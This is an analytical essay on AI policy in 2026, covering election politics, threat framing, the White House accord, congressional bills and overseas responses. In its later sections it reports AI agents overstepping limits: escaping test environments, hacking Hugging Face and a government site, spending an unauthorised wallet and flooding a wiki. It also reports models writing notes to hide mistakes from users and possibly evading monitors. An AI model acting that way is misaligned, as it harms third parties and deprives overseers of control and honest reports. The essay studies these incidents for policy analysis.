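Democrats will take control of Congress in January, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and will then decide which bills get hearings and votes. The election result is poor evidence that Americans voted against AI developers, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and voters had many other concerns. In September, more than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac that they preferred candidates who backed stricter rules for AI, but they did not have to give anything up to say so.

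Politicians' behaviour is somewhat better evidence that they think the issue can win votes. The Republican Nathaniel Moran argued after the election that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait that long to deliver them. None of the three main frontier AI bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. But the approaching Democratic majority could explain the shift even if members of Congress had learned nothing new about public opinion.

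A Democratic Congress also can't legislate alone, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers (290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes). A law before 2029 will probably need either his signature or many Republican votes.

The administration had started to change its position much earlier. According to Bullock, officials spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security and trying to override state safety laws, then changed their tone after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. In early June the White House issued an executive order seeking early access to new models. Public fear of losing control of AI had hardly changed since August 2025, so it can't by itself explain the timing of the White House's shift. A demonstration of what a model could do to computer networks is a better explanation.

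Congress followed a similar pattern. The Hugging Face incident in July barely affected the polls, but legislators announced several bills in the following weeks, some of which cited the incident. Existing public concern may still have mattered by making it politically safe for worried legislators to propose bills.

### Securitization

In international relations theory, securitization is a process by which governments come to take unusual measures against a danger. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, such as a president, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value and that ordinary procedures are too slow to save it. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that people would otherwise reject, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a ban without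 a hearing. If the audience isn't persuaded, the speaker has only attempted securitization.

Securitization theory is about how people come to treat something as a matter of survival, whether or not they are right. If enough people believed an asteroid was heading for Earth, they would see emergency powers as justified even if the asteroid didn't exist. The theory is useful for AI because speakers want to protect different things, such as American power from China or humanity from AI.

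Legislators can justify many safety measures without claiming that anyone's survival is at stake. They can require AI developers to submit to audits, as banks do, and to report accidents, as airlines do, as part of ordinary regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September when they announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. Their bill treats AI as a threat to both humanity and the American state. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems able to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

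### The race with China as a case for light rules

Seeing AI development as a race with China leads naturally to support for fast building and light rules. If the worst outcome is a Chinese victory, anything that delays an American company helps China. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the June draft, said America should "not regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. The draft would also have had federal agencies build coalitions on AI standards with friendly governments, expressly excluding China.

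Framing AI development as a race can also justify exceptional measures, although here the measures remove rules. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. In the theory's terms, this was a failed attempt at securitization because the measure never became law.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The title adapts "mutually assured destruction" because each country's rush to develop AI gives the other a reason to drop its own safeguards. Abiri accepts national security as the goal but thinks the case for deregulation rests on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI would last, that rules substantially slow developers, and that faster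 development makes a country safer.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Sacrificing safety for an advantage that lasts a few months seems unwise, but a short lead is also easy to lose, so this evidence can support arguments for or against putting the lead ahead of safety.

How much a rule would cost depends on whether it delays developers once or slows them continually. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and both countries progress at the same speed. A law that makes every developer wait two months for an audit before each release, while research continues, would cut the lead to four months and leave it there. A law that slowed American research itself by 10% would reduce the lead a little every month:

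lead after *t* months = 6 − 0.1 × *t*

The American lead would be gone after five years. It would last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American ones, since slower American progress would then slow Chinese progress too. Opponents of regulation should not use the second kind of law as an argument against the first.

Abiri also argues that clear rules can help companies, because uncertainty about liability makes them hesitate. Much of the research on how rules affect companies concerns environmental regulation, and one review Abiri cites found that such regulation usually has only small effects on competitiveness. That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI, because a developer that needs approval may have to wait, while a factory that fits a filter can keep producing. Abiri's claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" goes too far, since both carmakers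 also needed cheaper batteries and received government support.

The third part of the critique is the strongest. Abiri argues that unregulated AI would help hostile states spread propaganda in the near term, then make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually leave countries with systems they can't control. Winning the race against China would not prevent these harms. It also would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they came from an American developer.

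Abiri thinks the race argument survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. Some of those who use it benefit from it. In a March 2025 submission on federal AI policy, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". But American intelligence agencies also believe China aims to overtake the United States, so the rivalry is real even if it is a poor argument against audits.

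Most Americans don't accept the choice between AI safety and competition with China that race framing implies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, according to an Egyptian news report, 81% said safety should take priority over staying ahead, but 69% also thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China.

### Loss of control as a case for licences and treaties

Seeing the danger as loss of control supports licensing, audits and treaties, because a system can escape from a friendly developer as easily as from a hostile one. Rules must therefore cover domestic companies. Someone has to check a model before release, or even before its developer uses it internally, because an escape may be irreversible. A country that regulates only its own developers is also still exposed to other countries' developers, so it has reason to want an agreement that includes its rivals.

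The bills that followed the summer's incidents show how much the way a danger is described can shape the remedy. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require an off switch, which addresses the fear that nobody could stop a runaway system. The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, calls for ways to identify and monitor agents, which addresses the fear that they act without anyone noticing. Neither bill would do much for a worker who loses a job to an AI system that works as its owner intends.

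CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the balance between the two framings has changed. In the early debate after ChatGPT, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models and governments held a summit on AI safety. Later international meetings focused on investment, national sovereignty and AI adoption, while the US government worried about overregulation and fought state laws. Models became more capable over the same period, so the framing did not change because the danger had fallen.

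Politicians may also choose a description because it suits the policy they already want. A senator who has opposed regulation for thirty years could cite the race with China as another reason to oppose it. To test whether descriptions shape policy, researchers would need to find politicians who changed their description first and their policy later. Trump did almost the reverse when he signed a safety agreement two weeks after calling the danger to humanity a hoax, while still insisting that America must win the race.

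### Four responses

Four responses from autumn 2026 show how fears about AI lead to policy measures, though none yet places a new legal duty on a developer.

| Response | Fear | Trigger | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Models that hack on their own or help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks | Incidents at several developers; public warnings; approaching elections | Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight | None |
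| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Loss of control and catastrophic misuse | Agents breaking out of tests; experts' warnings | A federal regulator with power to block dangerous models | None unless Congress passes them |
| Australia's planned rules | A foreign company's agent entering government systems | The breach of a Medicare portal | Tougher rules on AI | None while they are only plans |
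| Britain's Manchester Compact | AI that improves itself without human direction | Concern that this point may be near | International principles on human control and independent checks | None yet; other governments would have to agree |

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it too, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The two-page document asks companies for four layers of protection, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists:

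- controls that monitor what a model can do and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The passage about breaking into systems followed several embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) also links the accord to the coming elections, because Trump's support for fast development had put him at odds with many voters.

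Trump's officials had distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, who attended the lunch, had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience". By endorsing these assessments, the president made a larger concession than the accord's length suggests. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

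Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no penalty for a company that ignores it. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also names no common auditor or testing method. A developer could therefore hire a lenient auditor, who might run easy tests and report no problems.

In October, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, gave another reason for doubt. He said voluntary promises would fail because there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, and a competitor each decide whether to delay their models for a thorough audit. The table gives Larkfield's profit in invented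 units, and the competitor faces the same choice.

| | Competitor audits | Competitor skips the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield audits | 8 | 3 |
| Larkfield skips the audit | 10 | 5 |

Larkfield earns 2 more by skipping the audit, whatever its competitor does. Both companies therefore skip it and each earn 5, although each would have earned 8 if both had kept their promise. With a fine of 3, skipping would earn Larkfield 7 instead of 10 if its competitor audits, and 2 instead of 5 if it doesn't. Auditing would then be better in either case, so both companies would audit and neither would pay the fine.

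The president may be able to apply some of that pressure without a law. His administration has already held back releases and barred Anthropic from defence work, so an executive who signed a "voluntary" accord had reason to take it seriously. His Super Intelligence Force has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But this pressure depends on what the president wants at the time, and a company can't know in advance what would satisfy him.

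The accord's signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord could serve as a trial run for legislation or as a way to avoid it, since a legislator who opposes a bill can now say that the companies have already agreed to act responsibly.

### Three proposals in Congress

The sponsors of the three main congressional proposals want a penalty, which the accord lacks. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who does the testing and how much of a developer's work requires permission.

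Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal, and its current version contains no binding federal safety standards. She and Obernolte introduced the first version on 23 July with sponsors from both parties. That version would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Independent organisations licensed by the government would review the companies. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the current version.

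Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. If so, a Democratic senator who fears loss of control and a Republican president who calls that fear a hoax support similar government powers. The main difference is that a law can specify the criteria for approval and allow developers to challenge a refusal in court.

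Schiff's stated fears about AI are unusually broad. In September he wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and said he had been hearing for years about an existential threat to humankind. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also draws a lesson from social media, which Congress left to regulate itself, and this comparison doesn't depend on AI being able to kill anyone.

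The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability rule closely matches the fear of rogue agents, because hacking laws usually require that someone knowingly broke in, and with a runaway agent there may be no such person.

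The draft would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would need far more staff before it could judge such limits well.

The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe the danger differently. Jacobs, a Democrat, complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy, the only Republican, didn't mention runaway AI in her statement. She wanted companies to show "they've done their homework" and to leave room for Utah's own rules, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). People can evidently support the same measure out of different fears, and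 a bill that needs votes from both parties may depend on that.

The draft bill's main weakness is its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, developers would not have to follow those measures until July 2028. Most of the law would come too late if Dario Amodei was right in September to fear a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Otherwise, the delay would give the regulator time to hire people who understand the models.

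### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November, reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

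The response looks excessive if judged only by the damage, but the break-in can also be alarming because it showed that a company on another continent could lose control of an agent and a foreign government could remain unaware of it for months.

The incident involved at least two failures that need different rules. OpenAI failed to keep its agent out of a government system, which stricter testing or containment might have prevented. The Australian government also learned of the breach very late, which a duty to report incidents quickly would address. The White House accord covers the first failure but offers Australia little help with the second, because its four layers send reports to a company's own board.

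Australia has less power over OpenAI than the United States does. It can set conditions for companies that sell to Australians and fine those that break them, but it can't easily inspect a laboratory in California. Still, the hack of an Australian government website influenced policy abroad. Eastland includes it among the events that increased public fear before the accord, so it helped to produce promises to another country's government.

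### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made loss of control central to his proposal on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which his office published on 30 November, calls on all nations to agree that humans must stay in control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

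His choice of an international agreement follows from the fear he described. If an AI system anywhere could start improving itself beyond human control, a British law would do little to protect Britain, because the leading developers are elsewhere. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

The G20 normally works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block or weaken the compact. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though his summit with Xi Jinping had made some progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Abiri argues that framing AI development as a race reduces international cooperation to nonbinding declarations of principle. A G20 declaration would not be binding unless governments followed it with a treaty or national laws.

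All seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment belong to the G20. People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international to national regulation, but Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Burnham can therefore expect public support in many of the countries he has to persuade, but the least in China and the United States, which build the most capable models.

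The compact may also delay binding rules in Britain. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December, reports that a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but that Burnham has indicated international principles should come first. Waiting makes sense if a British bill would only push developers to release their models elsewhere, but less so for measures that work in one country, such as requiring any company that sells AI in Britain to report incidents there.

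## Is the danger overestimated or underestimated?

Both regulating AI developers and leaving them unregulated have drawbacks, so it matters whether people have judged the danger well. The worst outcomes they fear have never happened, which makes the fears hard to check, but we can still ask whether a belief fits the evidence available at the time. The answer may differ between dangers, since the same person can worry too much about extinction and too little about hacking.

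### How a fear can be wrong before anything happens

A quiet period is weak evidence against a rare disaster. Suppose Ruth, the invented nurse, spreads her 5% chance of AI ending humanity evenly over the next 50 years, while a sceptic puts the total at 0.1%. Ruth then gives humanity a 99% chance of getting through the next decade, and the sceptic gives it 99.98%. If nothing happens by 2036, the odds that the sceptic is right rather than Ruth should rise by a factor of only

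0.9998 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.01

A weather forecaster can look back at all the days given a 5% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about one in twenty. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because people can only look back if extinction hasn't happened.

Comparing a belief with what people could have known at the time is more useful than comparing it with what happened later. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann did this for the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004). He found that the information needed to refute nearly all of the Bush administration's claims about the Iraqi threat was available before the war, both inside and outside the government. Those claims were wrong by the evidence of 2002, not only in hindsight. By contrast, someone who in 2015 dismissed the idea of AI agents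 hacking companies was wrong about 2026, but may have judged the evidence of 2015 well.

### Threat inflation and the Iraq war

Threat inflation means presenting or believing a danger to be greater than the evidence supports. Kaufmann gives four signs of it:

- claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible
- worst-case claims about many questions that have little to do with one another
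- a lower standard of proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence
- circular reasoning, as when officials took Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic comes close to a double standard. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other developers' models, but gave only Anthropic the label. Warnings of human extinction are harder to fault, because experts disagree so widely about how likely extinction is. Most of them would reject both the claim that it is certain and Donald Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax.

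Kaufmann also explains why the exaggeration worked. Before 2002, Americans mostly discussed whether their country could stop Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought it could. The administration changed the question to whether Iraq would attack Americans. People who had favoured containment could then support a war without changing their minds about whether Iraq's neighbours could be protected. Describing AI as a race can affect AI policy in a similar way, if people who want AI companies audited drop that demand once the question becomes how to beat China. The polls suggest that most Americans have not dropped it.

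Secrecy made it hard to contest the Bush administration's claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In October 2002 the administration published part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq but withheld forty caveats and dissents. Analysts who disagreed could only leak, and the public believed leaks less than it believed the president. Journalists also reported little dissent. In two weeks of television news in early 2003, more than half of the 393 people quoted were US officials, and only 4% were Americans who expressed doubt. A year after the invasion, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

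The causes are still open to dispute. In *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), Ronald Krebs offers a competing explanation of the role public debate played.

Much of the evidence about AI is secret too, including the White House's criteria for releasing models and its grounds for the Fable 5 directive. But officials can use secrecy either to exaggerate a danger or to hide one, for example by keeping the government's own test results from the public. Trump's authority can also raise or lower people's sense of the danger, because he stresses the danger from China and dismisses the danger to humanity.

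### Who gains from alarm

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, argues in an essay for Perry World House that AI companies, defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons all benefit from alarm about superintelligence. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that such groups tend to dominate debates about risk because the benefits of an expansive foreign policy go to a few people while everyone shares the costs. For example, a hypothetical $10 billion programme against Chinese AI would cost each American about $30, too little for most people to write to Congress about, but might earn its main contractor $1 billion.

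Officials have their own reason to lean towards alarm. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, points out that no leader wants to explain after an attack why nobody acted on the warnings, whereas nobody celebrates a leader for avoiding a needless war. If Pomeroy's findings apply to officials, feeling powerful may also make them see slightly more threat. Stigler offers military officers a list of sceptical questions, such as whether an opponent is making threats only to please an audience at home. He deliberately argues only the case against alarm, to balance writing that mostly argues for it.

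Stigler's main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy confronted the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba even though he put the chance of war at between one in three and even. By 1986 the Soviet arsenal had grown from 3,322 warheads to about 45,000, and the United States had survived. Stigler takes this as a strong sign that Kennedy exaggerated the threat from the missiles. But survival is weaker evidence than he suggests, because even with a 1% chance of nuclear war every year, the world would have had a 79% chance of getting through those 24 years without one.

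Stigler also thinks officials give too much attention to worst cases. He cites the political scientist John Mueller, who counts 20 steps that a terrorist group would have to complete to build a nuclear weapon from scratch. Failure at any step ends the attempt. If the group had an 80% chance at each step, its chance of completing all 20 would be

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%

An AI system that tried to take over the internet would also need many things to go right, but it could try again more easily than terrorists building a bomb. A hundred independent attempts, each with the same 1.2% chance, would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, since defenders learn from the ones they notice, so 69% is probably too high. But a system that can keep trying would still have a better than 1.2% chance of succeeding at least once.

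Stigler often recommends waiting to see whether a threat becomes real. That works when a government can still respond afterwards, as it usually can to a chatbot that helps with fraud, but it works badly for a system that nobody can get back under control.

### Sceptics of advanced AI

James Fearon's doubts about a disarming nuclear strike apply to one way that AI might overturn the balance of power. RAND's commentary *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do* (April 2025) gives a broader reason for doubt. Developing AI takes infrastructure, money and skilled people, which the United States and China already have in abundance, so a smaller country has little chance of using AI to overtake them. Even in Ukraine, where armies use huge numbers of drones, artillery was still far deadlier at the time of publication. If this is right, people who expect a small state to dominate the world through AI are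 overestimating the danger. The argument offers the United States and China much less reassurance about each other.

The commentary accepts that AI might greatly strengthen non-state armed groups by writing malicious code or helping with biological weapons. It also suggests that human-level AI may be decades away, a claim that looks less reliable after the progress of 2026.

Lindsay goes further and puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero. He argues that AI can predict and act but can't supply the judgement that war requires, such as deciding which goals are worth dying for. He borrows the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase that computers "don't give a damn". He worries more about overconfident generals and a financial crash when investors lose faith in AI.

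Few forecasters share his near-certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel survey from April and May 2026, which defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came by then, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. This implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Strictly, these are forecasts of when most of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had framed a question of this kind.

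Lindsay's point about judgement gives good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace generals but little reason to doubt that it can escape control, because an agent can break into a server without caring about anything. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face to solve a test question.

### Why people may underestimate the danger

Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so the availability heuristic may lead people to underrate the chance of one. Everyday use also makes AI seem less dangerous. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, describe AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Someone whose chatbot has just given them the wrong train time may find it hard to imagine the same technology taking over a computer network.

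Many powerful people benefit if the public and governments stay calm about AI. When several developers called for a slowdown in September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continued rapid development, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Nvidia might sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Trump presents the AI boom as his own achievement, so he too has something to lose. Neither these interests nor Anthropic's own are evidence enough to show which side is mistaken about the danger.

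The Cato Institute chapter is mainly about exaggeration, but it also tries to explain why governments often react slowly to new threats and why fears outlast the dangers that caused them. One likely reason is that established agencies and contractors earn their income from old threats, while nobody lobbies about new ones.

Forecasts of AI's abilities have repeatedly been too cautious. The evaluator METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median member of the public predicted 3 hours. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 3.1 hours with more than seven months of the year left.

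Mathematics was an even bigger surprise. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is a chance of

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6% a year

A year later, mathematicians had a proof, produced with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Testers have had similar surprises. For example, AI compromised the hardest simulated network at the UK's AI Security Institute sooner than the institute had expected.

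These misses don't directly show that experts underestimated the danger, since proving a theorem harms nobody. But experts on the panel think that faster progress is more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks. An expert who has underestimated the pace has probably given too little weight to rapid progress, and so underestimated the danger by their own reasoning.

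### What OpenAI's record of misbehaviour can show

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI set up a page listing cases in which its models had acted without authorisation. It had published 19 by 16 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, but it continued. Another model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

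These cases establish that OpenAI's agents sometimes cross clear boundaries to finish a task, and that the Hugging Face hack was not an isolated incident. They can't show how often this happens. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour and to findings that challenge its assumptions. A common but familiar fault may therefore never appear in its reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes the company's warning that its reports should not be "considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

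The list also leaves out whatever OpenAI has missed or chosen not to publish. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI about the July hack weeks after it happened. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been writing to a dormant German wiki, where the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) adds that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI knew about the episode but had not disclosed it because, the company said, it was not a security incident.

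Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. The apparent improvement since the summer may be partly real, because OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. But OpenAI usually took months to find or disclose a case, so it may not yet know about many from the autumn.

The rate of misbehaviour is more informative than a list of incidents. During training, models write summaries of their work so that they can continue it later, and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored, compared with 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. That is an eightfold fall, unless GPT-6 Astra has become better at hiding things from the monitors. But other kinds of misbehaviour can become more common at the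 same time. The British institute found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

To get from such cases to a catastrophe, we need at least three probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(agent defies its instructions) × P(nobody stops it in time) × P(mass death follows)

The published cases show that the first event happens, and the late discoveries suggest that the second is plausible. The cases give almost no information about the third, because the agents were trying to finish ordinary tasks and did little lasting damage. All 19 reports are consistent with a probability of one in ten for the third event, and also with one in a billion.

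The absence of a catastrophe so far is also limited evidence. If every run of an agent had the same independent chance *p* of causing one, *n* runs without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* above about 3 ÷ *n*. A million safe runs would therefore leave open a chance of 3 in a million per run. If companies then ran such agents a billion times, up to 3,000 catastrophes would still be consistent with the safe record. More safe runs would lower the limit on *p*, but only for agents similar to those already in use.

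### Experts, company staff and the public

One way to look for errors is to compare the views of people who know different amounts about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the 1,334 Anthropic staff surveyed in August expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the 10,980 US adults surveyed that month. By September the public figure had risen to 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

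The two groups disagree much less about the present. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each think today's AI can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expect AI to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. These answers concern ability rather than danger, but if the staff are right about the pace, the public has less time than it thinks to prepare for the harm or the benefits.

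The Forecasting Research Institute asks about danger more directly. Its panels include AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Year when AI can complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
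| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Experts and superforecasters are more likely than the public to expect a serious AI disaster and more likely to expect AI to do good overall. These views are compatible, just as someone can expect fatal car crashes and still think cars are worth having.

On human extinction, however, many voters are much more pessimistic than the typical expert. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. The median expert puts the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at no more than 10%, and extinction can't be more likely than that. The poll set no deadline, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. People who take the developers' talk of imminent superintelligence at face value are also much more pessimistic than the typical expert, since Murphy and colleagues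 found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of it.

The experts' figures are still worrying. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so even a 2% chance of losing that many means 16 million expected deaths.

AI researchers have given similar estimates. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them, and the median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the group asked other researchers how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. The second question covers only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome, so its answer should have been no higher than the first. A question's wording can evidently double experts' estimates, and these estimates are also three years old.

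### Does expertise improve judgement or select for belief?

People who work with AI every day may see dangers that others miss. They may also have chosen the work because they already thought AI would change the world. Suppose that Anthropic recruited from a population with the same views as US adults in general, and that working there changed nobody's mind. People who expect a Nobel-level discovery would then have to be about 16 times as likely as others to end up at the company:

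(0.91 ÷ 0.09) ÷ (0.39 ÷ 0.61) ≈ 16

Selection that strong is possible at a company founded by people with firm beliefs about AI, but experience probably explains part of the gap, since staff use AI constantly and sometimes try models before the public can. The effect of use is visible outside the company too. TecnoAndroid reports that 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work think it will manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never used it, though selection can again explain some of the difference. Staff also have a financial reason for optimism, since Anthropic's value depends on what its future models can do.

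*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the least worried of the 111 AI experts it surveyed were the least familiar with basic ideas from AI safety research. Learning these ideas may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

Past forecasts could help settle who judges best. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Subject knowledge gave no clear advantage over general forecasting skill, at least for events within three years, but the result can't show which group is right about 2100.

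### Each fear separately

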